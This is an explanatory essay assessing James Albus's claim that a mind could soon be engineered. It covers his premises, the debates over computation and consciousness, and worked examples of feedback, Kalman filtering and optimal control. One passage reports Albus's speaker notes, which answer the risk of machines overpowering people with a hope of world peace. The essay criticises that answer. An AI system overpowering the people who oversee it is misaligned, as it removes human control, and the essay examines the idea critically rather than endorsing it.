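# Whether neuroscience, control theory and computing can yield a theory of intelligence and, soon, an engineered mind

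## The claim that a mind can soon be engineered

In *Engineering of Mind* (2001), the engineers James Albus and Alexander Meystel argued that a computational theory of mind was emerging and that engineers would be able to build minds with it. A theory of intelligence, in this sense, is a general account of how animals and machines produce intelligent behaviour, and it must make testable predictions and guide design. An engineered mind is a built system that could do most of the cognitive tasks people can do, including unfamiliar ones, whether or not it has experiences.

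Albus made the claim most boldly in a talk on the book. On the last slide of the talk, *Engineering of Mind* (2001), he concluded that the engineering of mind is feasible and that "truly intelligent systems are imminent". The slides are undated, and the year given here is the book's.

Albus came to the subject through hardware. In the 1960s he designed electro-optical systems for more than 15 NASA spacecraft, according to a contributor's note in the *Journal of Mind Theory* (2008). In 1971 he published a theory of the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, two years after David Marr had published a similar one. In his retrospective *A New Approach to Manipulator Control*, he described how the theory gave him a learning controller for robot arms, and how the controller led to the Real-time Control System (RCS), a layered design for intelligent machines. He founded the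 Intelligent Systems Division at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and led it for 20 years. In *An Engineering Perspective on Reverse Engineering the Brain*, a set of slides from about 2010, he valued his intelligent-control projects at roughly $100 million over 43 years, with clients including the Army, the Navy, NASA, the Bureau of Mines and the Postal Service. The publisher of *Engineering of Mind* recommended the book to engineers, computer scientists, researchers and students, so Albus was mostly addressing people who wanted to know what to build.

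### The vocabulary

Albus described the brain much as an engineer would describe a control computer. Its basic element is the neuron, or nerve cell, which takes in many signals and sends out one. Albus, in *Reverse Engineering the Brain*, a conference paper of 2008, wrote this as

p_k(t) = H_k(S(j, t))

where S(j, t) is the list of input signals at time t, numbered by j, H_k is the function that neuron k performs on them, and p_k(t) is its output. The formula has a blank in it. It tells nobody what H_k is for any real neuron, and filling in the blank is most of the work.

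Albus treated the synapse, the junction where one neuron's signal reaches another, as an electronic gate and as the place where the brain stores long-term memories. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, about 2,000 square centimetres in area and 3 millimetres thick in humans. It has six layers and looks much the same throughout. Albus inferred from this uniformity that one kind of computing unit, repeated about a million times, might perform the functions of the whole cortex.

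In a feedback loop, a system measures the result of its action and uses it to correct the next one, as a thermostat does with a heater. Albus thought that neuroscientists acknowledged these loops without appreciating their importance. When the output of a group of neurons feeds back into its input, the group can hold a value and keep its place in a sequence, so it can carry out a plan step by step. It can also oscillate or become unstable, which is a common drawback of feedback in machines too.

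A world model is an internal representation of the surroundings that a system uses to estimate their state and to predict what its actions will do. In Albus's design, the system uses the model for perception by predicting its next sensor readings and correcting the model by the difference between the predicted and actual readings. To choose an action, it tries out possible plans on the model and picks the one with the best predicted result. If a cyclist passes behind a parked van, a driverless car with a world model keeps estimating where the cyclist is, although its cameras show only the van, and it can predict what would happen if it kept its speed.

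A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is how many a machine does each second. Albus estimated the human brain's computing power at between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second, a thousandfold range.

### The argument in six steps

Albus spread his reasons over several texts, chiefly the talk and an earlier journal paper, Albus (1991), in *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*. In order, they come to this:

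1. Every process of the mind has a computational equivalent. Imagination, for example, is modelling and simulation, and emotion is a judgment of good and bad.
2. Control theory and signal processing supply the methods. Control theorists understand how feedback keeps a machine stable, and engineers of sonar and radar know how to combine noisy signals and judge how far to believe them.
3. Neuroscience supplies the design. The brain is "first and foremost a control system", and researchers are finding out how its parts connect and what they compute.
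4. A single architecture can join the methods to the design. Albus's candidate was RCS.
5. Computers are nearly powerful enough.
6. Therefore people can engineer a mind, and soon.

In his 2008 paper in the *Journal of Mind Theory*, Albus listed the first premise among the assumptions he accepted "as true without proof", and added that many philosophers would disagree. A reader who rejects the premise can accept everything Albus says about control theory and computers and still deny the conclusion.

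The other premises are also independent of each other. Albus could be right about what neuroscientists know but wrong about how fast computers run, or the reverse. Even if he were wrong about the neuroscience, his conclusion could still be true, since engineers might build a mind using a design that draws little on the brain.

The weakest part of the claim is probably the word "soon". Even if all five premises hold, somebody still has to do the work, as Albus knew. In the talk, he listed a major engineering effort in sensors, perception, world modelling and behaviour generation, and wrote underneath "Will be done!" He expected this because manufacturers, hospitals, transport companies and armies would want the productivity and would pay for the technology. That is a fair reason to expect effort, but it is a reason to expect success only if the remaining problems are engineering problems that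 money and staff can solve without a discovery nobody has made.

The term "truly intelligent" is also imprecise. In 1991 Albus defined intelligence as the ability of a system to act appropriately in an uncertain environment, where an appropriate action is one that raises the probability of success. He wanted a definition broad enough to cover a bee, a spot-welding robot and Einstein, and he ranked the thermostat lowest among machines. Under this definition, intelligence comes in degrees, which depend on computing power, the quality of the algorithms, and the knowledge and values in memory. The definition sets no point at which a machine becomes "truly" intelligent, so an engineer could satisfy it with an excellent submarine controller that is far from being a mind.

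### Explaining a mind and building one

In the slides of about 2010, Albus separated the engineering goal of building machines that do what the brain does from the scientific goals of understanding how the brain does it and how it learns to do it. People have often reached one kind of goal long before the other. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out what limits the efficiency of a heat engine. Physicists have understood since the 1930s how fusion powers the Sun, but no one has yet built a commercial fusion power station.

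A theory of the brain has to make predictions that an experiment on brains could refute, while a design has to work. If a robot built on Albus's plan drives well, that is strong evidence that the plan is good engineering but only weak evidence that brains follow it, because other plans might produce the same driving.

Albus did not always separate understanding a mind from building one. In *Reverse Engineering the Brain* he wrote that reverse engineering implies understanding how a thing works, and then defined functional equivalence as producing statistically the same output from the same input. A builder could achieve that equivalence without the understanding. Albus clearly expected to achieve both, starting with the brain's functional architecture and turning to learning afterwards. In his view, genes lay down the architecture and learning makes only microscopic changes within it. He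 had already held in 1991 that a system could be intelligent without learning. His programme therefore required people to work out the design of a mind largely by hand.

### Cybernetics, the earlier attempt

Others had tried to join these fields half a century before. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed that networks of idealised neurons, each either on or off, can carry out logical operations. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the movement in his book *Cybernetics* (1948), which treated feedback as a principle common to animals and machines. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a device of four coupled units that responded to a disturbance by changing its own settings at random until it became stable, and in *Design for a Brain* (1952) he explained adaptation in animals along the same lines. Wiener took his title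 from the Greek for steersman, and Albus used a similar image in 1991 when he suggested that a control theorist might define intelligence as a knowledgeable "helmsman of behavior". The cyberneticians had a theory of feedback and a logical model of neurons, but they had no wiring diagram of any brain and hardly any computers. When McCulloch and Pitts published, engineers had not yet finished the first general-purpose electronic computer.

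### How Albus's confidence grew

Albus was much more cautious in his 1991 paper than in the talk. He opened the paper by warning that much about intelligence would "remain beyond human comprehension for a very long time". He wrote that many fields were advancing but lacked a general model to tie them together, and he offered the broad outlines of one. He set it out in axioms and theorems, though he admitted that he had proved few of the theorems. He used "theorem" to mean a statement that he felt someone could demonstrate.

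Five years later, in *The Engineering of Mind*, Albus (1996) still called the mind "a mysterious and inaccessible phenomenon", but he now thought that its components, including perception, memory, emotion and attention, were becoming well defined. In *Engineering Intelligent Systems*, Albus (1998) saw good evidence that the ancient mysteries of the mind were "yielding to scientific inquiry". The book, with its emerging theory, and the talk came afterwards.

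The later texts alternate between confidence and caution. Albus (2006), in *Toward a Computational Theory of Mind*, judged such a theory feasible. He opened the 2008 version by announcing "a historical tipping point", but two pages later he called what followed "by no means a fully formed" theory, only a framework that might eventually lead to one. In the conference paper of the same year, he wrote that reverse engineering the brain "might be feasible in the near term". By about 2010, he was writing that the science and technology were ready.

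His account of the missing piece changed much less. In 1991 Albus said the fields lacked a unified framework. In 2008 he wrote that the missing piece was a theoretical framework to integrate the levels of the brain, from the molecules in a cell membrane up to the whole nervous system. That complaint is narrower, and he had proposals for meeting it, but the theory he said was missing was still the one whose arrival he had been announcing since the late 1990s. He said progress "is rapid" in the 1991 paper, the 1996 abstract, the talk and the slides of about 2010. The clear growth over that period was in the speed of computers and the list of machines that ran on RCS. His confidence seems to have followed those more closely than any advance in theory.

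### Why now

Enthusiasts had been promising an engineered mind for decades, and in 2001 Albus explained why people should now believe it was close. He told his audience that earlier efforts had failed because they lacked computing power, knowledge about intelligent systems and a method of systems engineering, not for lack of trying "or for lack of hype". He argued that all three had arrived or were about to. Computers were on course to reach the brain's range of computing power. Researchers now knew how to formalise decisions by attaching values to outcomes, and how to use an internal model for both perception and behaviour. Engineers had also learned to handle complexity by splitting a large task into layers that work at different scales of space and time. Albus thought this last point had been settled by Demo III, an Army programme of experimental unmanned vehicles that used the latest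 version of RCS. His fourth reason was that the military and industry were providing funding.

The reasoning has the form of a diagnosis: earlier attempts failed because certain things were absent, those things are now present, so the next attempt should succeed. It works if the list of absent things is complete. Nobody can check that in advance, and people who had explained earlier failures by a shorter list would have been just as confident. Demo III also bears on less than Albus wanted from it, since a vehicle that crosses rough ground tests an architecture for vehicles. (He gave years for when such vehicles would drive as well as people, and no year for a mind.)

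Funding is evidence of what funders believe, and their beliefs can change. Albus's cerebellum-based controller appeared just after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published *Perceptrons*, a critique of what simple neural networks can compute. He recalled that interest in such networks and funding for them then "evaporated for almost a decade", which he thought was an over-reaction. By his account, funders had abandoned a promising line of work for poor reasons, so they could presumably also support an unpromising one.

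### The Decade of the Mind

In May 2007 the Krasnow Institute for Advanced Study at George Mason University, which Albus joined after he retired from NIST, held a symposium on a national research programme on the mind. A letter in *Science*, *A proposal for a decade of the mind initiative* (Albus, Bekey and colleagues, 2007), followed in September. It lists its ten signatories alphabetically, so Albus's place at the head of the list doesn't indicate how much he contributed. The plan was to spend $4 billion of federal money over ten years. Sullivan (2014), in *Is the Next Frontier in Neuroscience a 'Decade of the Mind'?*, lists the four areas the signatories chose: healing mental disorders, understanding the aspects of mind that seem uniquely human, improving education, and modelling the mind with computers and artificial intelligence.

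The signatories had to argue that the goal was within reach but still required funding. They wrote that a deep scientific understanding of how the mind perceives, thinks and acts was "within our grasp", in a passage quoted in *Decade of the Mind* (2008), by the psychiatrist Manfred Spitzer. Sullivan reports that they also wrote that a fundamental understanding of how the brain gives rise to the mind was "still lacking". James Olds, the director of the Krasnow Institute and Albus's ally in this campaign, was blunter. He called brain science "an exhaustive collection of facts without a theory" in a *Washington Post* article, which Dharmendra Modha, one of the signatories, excerpted on his website in *What Makes Up My Mind?* (2007). Two years later Olds told *Popular Science* (2009) that neuroscience was "finally ready for its Einstein to appear". He was describing a field that still lacked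 a theory six or more years after Albus had seen one emerging.

Spitzer supported the proposal but doubted the part Albus cared about most. He argued that information technology was already driving Western economies, so there was little need for public money to speed up the development of intelligent machines. This made one of Albus's own reasons an argument against the request, because if industry was paying, the government could spend its money on education and on the higher mental functions.

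Olds and his colleagues hoped for a place in the 2010 federal budget, and told *Popular Science* that they were in contact with the incoming Obama administration. In April 2013 President Obama announced a programme with a different emphasis, the BRAIN Initiative, and in June 2014 the National Institutes of Health called for $4.5 billion over ten years for their part of it. The Society for Neuroscience reported in *NIH Seeks $4.5 Billion Over 10 Years for BRAIN Initiative* (2014) that the purpose was to develop technologies with which researchers could fill "major gaps in our knowledge about the brain". This approach suits researchers who think they need better instruments before they can have a theory.

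### The risks Albus listed

Near the end of the talk, Albus asked what would follow if engineers succeeded. He expected enough wealth to pay for health care, education and pensions and to eliminate poverty. He also expected intelligent weapons to outperform manned ones and revolutionise warfare. He then listed risks and answered each in a few words.

| Risk | Albus's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Mass unemployment | The historical evidence is against it |
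| Loss of income | Productivity creates wealth, jobs and ownership |
| Idleness and boredom | The rich are seldom idle or bored |
| Loss of control over destiny | People gain freedom to pursue their interests |
| Being overpowered by superior intelligence | It might bring world peace and economic justice |

These are speaker's notes, and Albus may have said more aloud, but his answer on unemployment is hard to reconcile with the rest of the talk. His historical evidence comes from machines that took over some human abilities and left people to work with the others, whereas he was predicting a machine with all of them. His point about the rich depends on displaced workers owning a share of the machines, and he did not explain how they would get it.

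In his reply on superior intelligence, he expresses a hope about what the machines would do after overpowering people, but does not deny that they might overpower them. His 1991 paper may explain why this worried him so little. In it, he assumed that designers, programmers and operators typically set an intelligent machine's goals and criteria for success, much as natural selection sets them for an animal. On that assumption, a superior machine would still be working towards goals that people had given it. He does not say in the talk what to do if it were not.

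## Whether mental processes can be reproduced by computation

In the 2001 talk, Albus defined the mind as a set of processes that run in the brain, and he gave a one-line computational equivalent for each of twelve processes. His account is more specific than the premise most cognitive scientists work from. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, they generally agree that minds process information and consider this highly unlikely to turn out false, but they are far from knowing what kind of processing it is.

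| Mental process | Albus's equivalent | What the equivalent amounts to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagination | Visualisation, modelling and simulation | A function: trying out events on a model |
| Thought | Analysis of what is imagined | A function, if imagination is one |
| Reason | Logic applied to thinking | A function |
| Emotion | Value judgment, evaluation of good and bad | A function, plus the assumption that rating a thing as bad is feeling bad about it |
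| Feeling | Experience of sensory input | No function: "experience" restates what needs explaining |
| Perception | Transformation of sensation into knowledge | A function, if "sensation" means a sensor's signal |
| Knowledge | Organised information | A kind of data, so a telephone directory qualifies |
| Communication | Transfer of knowledge | A function |
| Intelligence | Ability to acquire and use knowledge | An ability that a test could measure |
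| Intuition | Built-in knowledge | A claim about where some knowledge comes from |
| Awareness | Knowledge of the world situation | A function, plus the assumption that holding information is being aware of it |
| Consciousness | Including oneself in the world model | A function, plus the assumption that having this function is being conscious |

Albus's entry for imagination is among the most convincing. A person who wonders whether a sofa will fit through a door and a program that rotates a model of the sofa do the same job. His entry for emotion is half convincing. A driverless car that assigns a high penalty to a cliff edge will keep away from it, as a frightened driver would, so Albus has described something that fear does, but he has given no reason to think that the car is afraid.

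Albus's definition of consciousness has the same gap. A robot vacuum cleaner that marks its own position on its map of a flat includes itself in its world model. A reader can accept that the vacuum cleaner is slightly conscious or conclude that the definition leaves something out, and he offers no argument for choosing between them. The entry for intuition, by contrast, is false in some familiar cases, such as an experienced chess player's sense of a good move, which comes from years of practice.

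Part of the difficulty is that "equivalent" can mean two things. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called a program weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also produces them by the same process. The functional equivalence that Albus asked for in 2008 is the weak kind. Showing that a program is equivalent in either sense would not establish whether it has any experiences.

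John Searle raised a more radical worry in 1992, arguing that any sufficiently complex object, even a wall, runs any program under some description, because an observer can always label its physical states with the right 0s and 1s. If so, the premise that the brain computes would be empty, and confirming it would be no discovery. The usual reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to David Chalmers among others, is that the labelled states must also cause one another in the way the program requires, and would have to do so for other inputs too. Computers meet this condition and walls do not. Researchers can investigate whether brains meet it for a given program, so the premise has content.

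### Which conclusions would trouble an engineer

Critics of the premise reach different conclusions. Some hold that no machine could behave as intelligently as a person. If they are right, the engineering claim is false, because Albus promised intelligent behaviour.

Other critics accept that a machine could behave intelligently but deny that it would understand or experience anything. If they are right, the engineering claim could still be true, because an engineered mind needs only the abilities of a human mind. But several rows of the table would be wrong. Whether the machine understands or experiences anything would also matter a great deal to anyone deciding how to treat it.

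It is also possible that such a machine could exist but that nobody could build it with feasible resources. An engineered mind would then not arrive soon, and the whole project would fail in practice, even if Albus's view of the mind is sound.

### The Chinese room

Searle gave the best-known argument that behaviour can be intelligent without understanding in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle understands no Chinese, but by following the rules and matching shapes to shapes, he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. He argued that a computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

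The best reply is that any understanding would belong to the whole system, including the rulebook, and Searle is only one part of it. Nobody expects a single part of a Chinese speaker's brain to understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His critics respond that his head would then contain a second process he has no access to, so his sincere report that he doesn't understand would be evidence about him, not about that process. Neither side has a test for whether the second process understands, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the debate inconclusive at best.

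Albus built robots, so he might have preferred another reply, that connecting the program to cameras and arms would make its symbols depend on real things. Searle answered that the camera signals would reach him in the room as more symbols. His answer seems to dismiss the reply too quickly, because a word plausibly gets part of its meaning from a link to the things it refers to, and the original room had no such link. Even with that link, the robot might have no experiences.

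Searle assumed in his Chinese room argument that the room's answers were perfect. Engineers who could build such a room would already have much of what Albus promised.

### Whether experience needs a living body

Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. His opponents observe that a simulation of a calculation is itself a calculation. The two sides therefore disagree about whether simulating experience would only represent it, as with the storm, or produce it, as with the calculation. Recent work on consciousness has tried to give reasons for one answer or the other.

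The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism*, argued that consciousness may depend on being alive. A computer program can run on different machines, but Seth thinks that what a brain does cannot be separated from its material in this way, because a neuron's activity is closely tied to its chemistry and to keeping itself alive. He also thinks that the brain's predictions serve mainly to regulate the body, and that emotion and the sense of being a self arise from this regulation. He concluded that conscious machines are unlikely on the present course of development, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

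Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2026) took a position between the two camps in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*. They accept that brains compute, but argue that they do so differently from digital computers. Brains mix discrete signals with continuous ones, and events at one scale, such as a cell membrane, cannot be separated from events in the whole network. A faithful copy of the network's wiring would therefore miss part of the computation. Their view seems to allow for a conscious artefact made of something other than chips.

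Chalmers made the main argument for the other side in the 1990s. He imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If the finished electronic brain has no experience, either the experience vanished when a single neuron was replaced, or it faded gradually while the person sincerely reported that everything looked as vivid as ever. Chalmers found both outcomes hard to believe and inferred that experience depends on how the brain is organised, whatever it is made of. Someone who agrees with Seth can object to the first step, because a part that did everything a neuron does might have to be a living cell.

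These are arguments about plausibility, and no one has a way to measure consciousness in a machine that both sides would accept. Seth's case seems strong enough to make it unsafe to rely on Albus's one-line definition of consciousness. But it does little to weaken the engineering claim, because Seth allows that a machine could be intelligent without being conscious.

### Skill and common sense

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that skilled people do not consult rules, and that nobody could write down rules that would reproduce their behaviour. For example, a rule that drivers should slow down when a pedestrian stands near the kerb has exceptions, such as when the pedestrian is waiting for a bus. Recognising the exceptions takes further rules, which have exceptions too. People escape this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing give them a sense of what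 matters in a situation. A programmer who tries to write common sense down as facts and rules will therefore never finish.

Fodor had a related worry, although he was a leading defender of the computational view. Any belief can turn out to be relevant to any other, so a thinking machine would seem to have to check everything it knows after each new event to find out what has changed. This is one version of the frame problem. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, classifies Fodor's argument as a conjecture that human-level thought may take too much computation. He notes that Fodor did not claim people always solve the problem exactly. A machine that solved it roughly, as people do, would be good enough.

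The strongest answer to Dreyfus is that the rules a computer follows need not be rules about pedestrians. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. It acquires a skill when training adjusts the connections over many examples. The underlying computer does only arithmetic, and no programmer has stated what counts as a pedestrian about to cross. Similarly, an astronomer can use equations to calculate a planet's path even though the planet does not move by solving them. Neural networks model perception and movement well, which symbolic programs handle badly, and they have since acquired a good deal of everyday competence.

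Dreyfus knew about this reply. He later doubted that networks would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and bodies. This is a prediction about particular machines, so their performance can count against it. His original argument is a stronger objection to Albus's approach than to that of later engineers, because Albus expected people to work out most of the design by hand.

### Gödel's theorem

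The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (1989) used a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that no computer can match a human mind. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. For any formal system F that is strong enough for arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then F cannot prove G, so G is true.

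Lucas argued that no machine has the same mathematical ability as he does. Such a machine would correspond to a formal system F, which has its own Gödel sentence G. The machine could not prove G, but Lucas held that he could see G is true. He concluded that he was not that machine, and that the same argument applies to any other machine.

The weak step is "I can see that G is true". Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F itself can prove that much. To conclude that G is true, Lucas has to know that F, here a complete description of his own mathematical thinking, is consistent. People have no guarantee that their own thinking is consistent. Gottlob Frege believed that his system for the foundations of arithmetic was consistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction in it.

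Hilary Putnam raised this objection as early as 1960. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) lists Alan Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman among the specialists who worried about assuming that human thinkers are infallible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stanisław Krajewski later argued that Lucas's way of proving his claim leads to a contradiction. Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his own theorem: either the mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems no human mind could ever solve. He favoured the first alternative but did not claim to have proved it.

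Even a sound version of Penrose's argument would not show that engineering a mind is impossible. As Guerzhoy points out, Penrose allows that thinking may be a computational process in some sense, though one beyond any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer. Penrose looked for the source of this ability in undiscovered physics of the brain. If he were right, engineers would have to discover that physics and build a device that uses it. Albus's timetable would be hopeless and digital computers would not be enough, but the project would still make sense.

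### Learning human behaviour from data

Another objection comes from people who accept Albus's first premise. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) assume that cognition is a form of computation, but claim to prove that making a system with human-like cognition is intractable, which means that the resources needed grow out of all proportion to the size of the problem. If a method takes n² steps, a problem of size 300 takes 90,000 steps. If it takes 2^n steps, the same problem takes more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

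They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many samples as she has time for from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the behaviours that people may show in them. The samples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. She must find a program no longer than a limit K. With a probability that is not negligible, the program A that she finds must satisfy

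Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn from D, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. n is the length of the situation's description, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

This is a very low bar. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and 4 of them are human-like in each situation. Guessing then succeeds about 0.39 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and the margin over guessing is 1/n², Dr Ingenia's program needs to succeed about 0.40 per cent of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar low on purpose, because if even meeting it is intractable, building a convincing human-like mind should be harder still.

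The proof uses a result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara (2022) about a different puzzle. The solver is given samples that each pair a string of n bits with a single bit, and is told that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Hirahara proved that telling these cases apart is intractable. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it many times on the samples, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best. If that program beat chance, she would know that the perfect predictor exists. She would have solved the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so the fast learning method cannot exist. Like most results of this kind, the argument depends on a widely believed but unproven assumption that certain problems have no fast solution.

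Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly, including the ones in Hirahara's puzzle, which have no connection with people. A method could therefore learn from human behaviour and still fail on the puzzle. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no fast method learns from every such distribution, and specialists already knew that some easily computed functions are hard to learn.

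Guerzhoy shows how much the gap matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step works as before, so learning to recognise these images should be intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same kind of substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

The networks succeeded with ImageNet because their inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others, happened to suit natural images. Human behaviour is also highly structured. A chess player makes legal moves, for example, which alone rules out most of the distributions that the proof allows. To repair the proof, one would have to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that this distribution is hard to learn.

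The most promising way to repair the argument starts from van Rooij and colleagues' own claim that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Human behaviour would then include examples as hard as any in the puzzle. Guerzhoy doubts that this works, because people have little working memory and write down their intermediate steps. The learning problem may become much easier if the data include those steps. Otherwise it may be hard for the uninteresting reason that the learner lacks information it needs, as when it has to predict a coded message without seeing the key.

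The low bar also weakens the argument, because language models, which learn to predict text that people wrote, produce acceptable sentences far more often than random strings of letters would. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that such systems are "decoys" that look human only in easy tests, and that success in simple situations will not carry over to complex ones. Success on problems of one size does not refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with size. But the theorem gives no size at which failure must begin, so it cannot show that the situations people face are beyond reach.

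Guerzhoy has since added an argument from evolution. If producing creatures with human abilities is intractable for any physical process, then either the standard assumption about hard problems is false or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. This is a good reason to doubt that every way of producing minds is intractable. It is a weaker reason to expect engineers to succeed, because they lack the billions of years and the planet that evolution had, and because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour.

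Guerzhoy lists his reply as published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, where the original paper appeared. His objection to the proof looks decisive, but he notes that he has not proved the opposite, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is easy to learn in full.

Even a repaired proof might not apply to Albus's proposal. Dr Ingenia sees only samples of behaviour, whereas Albus wanted to take the design from the brain, which would give an engineer information that those samples lack. That information would be a source of inductive bias, much as genes are for a child if Albus was right that they lay down the brain's architecture. Van Rooij and colleagues do consider engineers who work piece by piece, and argue that anyone who could quickly model the parts of cognition and put them together could quickly model the whole, which would contradict their theorem. But this argument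 assumes that the theorem applies to human behaviour, which they have not proved.

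## What control theory and signal processing supply

Even if every mental process has a computational equivalent, building a mind requires methods for turning measurements into sensible actions. Albus's second premise was that control theorists and signal engineers already have these methods. The main ones are feedback, state estimation and optimal control. Engineers can state exactly when each works, which makes it fairly easy to see what each leaves to the designer.

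### Feedback and delay

Suppose a shower is 10 degrees too cold and the person in it keeps adjusting the tap, correcting a fraction k of the error each time. If e(t) is the error at step t, then

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t) = (1 − k)·e(t)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error shrinks toward zero if k is between 0 and 2. With k = 0.5, an error of 10 becomes 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. With k = 1.5, the person overcorrects every time, but the error still gets smaller, going from 10 to −5, then 2.5, then −1.25.

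Real showers behave worse than this because hot water takes time to travel along the pipe. If the person is always reacting to the temperature of one step earlier, the rule becomes

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−1)

and the error dies away only if k is between 0 and 1. With k = 1.5, a sudden error of 10 now leads to 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, 36.25, and the swings keep growing. The person is as quick and as accurate as before, but the information is one step old.

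An engineer can deal with a delay by choosing a smaller k, which makes the correction slower, or by predicting what the error will be when the correction takes effect. Animals often can't wait for a slow correction. People need more than a tenth of a second to react to what they see, and a tennis ball served at 180 kilometres an hour travels 5 metres in a tenth of a second, so a player can't return a serve by correcting only the errors she sees and has to predict where the ball will be.

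Even without a delay, feedback also cannot start until something has gone wrong. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. A centre in the cow's brain increases heat production, but only after the blood cools. The temperature in the brain nevertheless rises without any initial fall, because nerves in the skin detect the cold air and the cow starts warming itself early, with the feedback loop as a reserve. To act early, the cow needs some link, inherited or learned, between cold skin and the cooling that would follow. Feedback alone requires much less knowledge, only the direction of the error and a rough idea of how strongly to respond.

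### Estimating a state from noisy measurements

The standard method for combining a prediction with a measurement is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. Suppose a car's computer predicts from the car's earlier speed that it is 10 metres past a junction, with a variance of 4. (Variance is the average squared error, so the typical error is 2 metres.) A sensor then gives 12 metres, with a variance of 1. The filter calculates a gain K, the share of the disagreement that it should accept:

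K = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

new estimate = 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 11.6

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The result is closer to the sensor's reading because the sensor is more reliable. The result's variance is lower than that of either source, so even a poor prediction improves the estimate. The filter then predicts the next position. If the car moves about 3 metres per step and the uncertainty of the movement adds 1.2 to the variance, the next prediction is 14.6 metres with a variance of 2. The next gain is 2/3, so the filter gives the sensor a little less weight than before.

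This is the simplest form of Albus's account of perception, with a world model made up of one number and a rule for updating it. No other method gives a smaller average squared error when the system is linear, meaning that effects are proportional to causes, and the noise is independent and bell-shaped with known variance.

The filter depends heavily on somebody knowing the variances. Suppose rain has raised the sensor's true variance to 16 and nobody has updated the filter. It still reports a variance of 0.8 for its estimate, but the true figure is 10.4, much worse than the 4 it would have had if it had ignored the sensor. Engineers can detect this, for example by checking whether the differences between predictions and measurements are larger than they should be. But they have to choose which quantities to estimate beforehand. The filter can track a car's position, but it cannot discover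 from the millions of points of light in a camera image that cars exist.

### Choosing actions for their long-term results

Optimal control deals with actions whose benefits come later. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to reduce a long sequence of choices to one choice at a time. His equation is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of being in state s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a there, and P(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

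Suppose a robot can earn 5 now and end up in a state worth nothing, or earn 1 now and have an even chance of reaching a state worth 20 or a state worth nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the second option is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the first is worth 5, so the robot should take the second. If the state values are correct, the robot can act well in the long term by looking only one step ahead.

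The values are hard to find. The simplest method keeps a table with one entry for each state and updates the entries repeatedly until they stop changing. If ten variables describe the state and each can take 100 values, the table has 100^10 = 10^20 entries. A computer that updated a billion entries a second would take about 3,200 years to go through the table once. An arm with six joints has twelve variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its table would be 10,000 times longer. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

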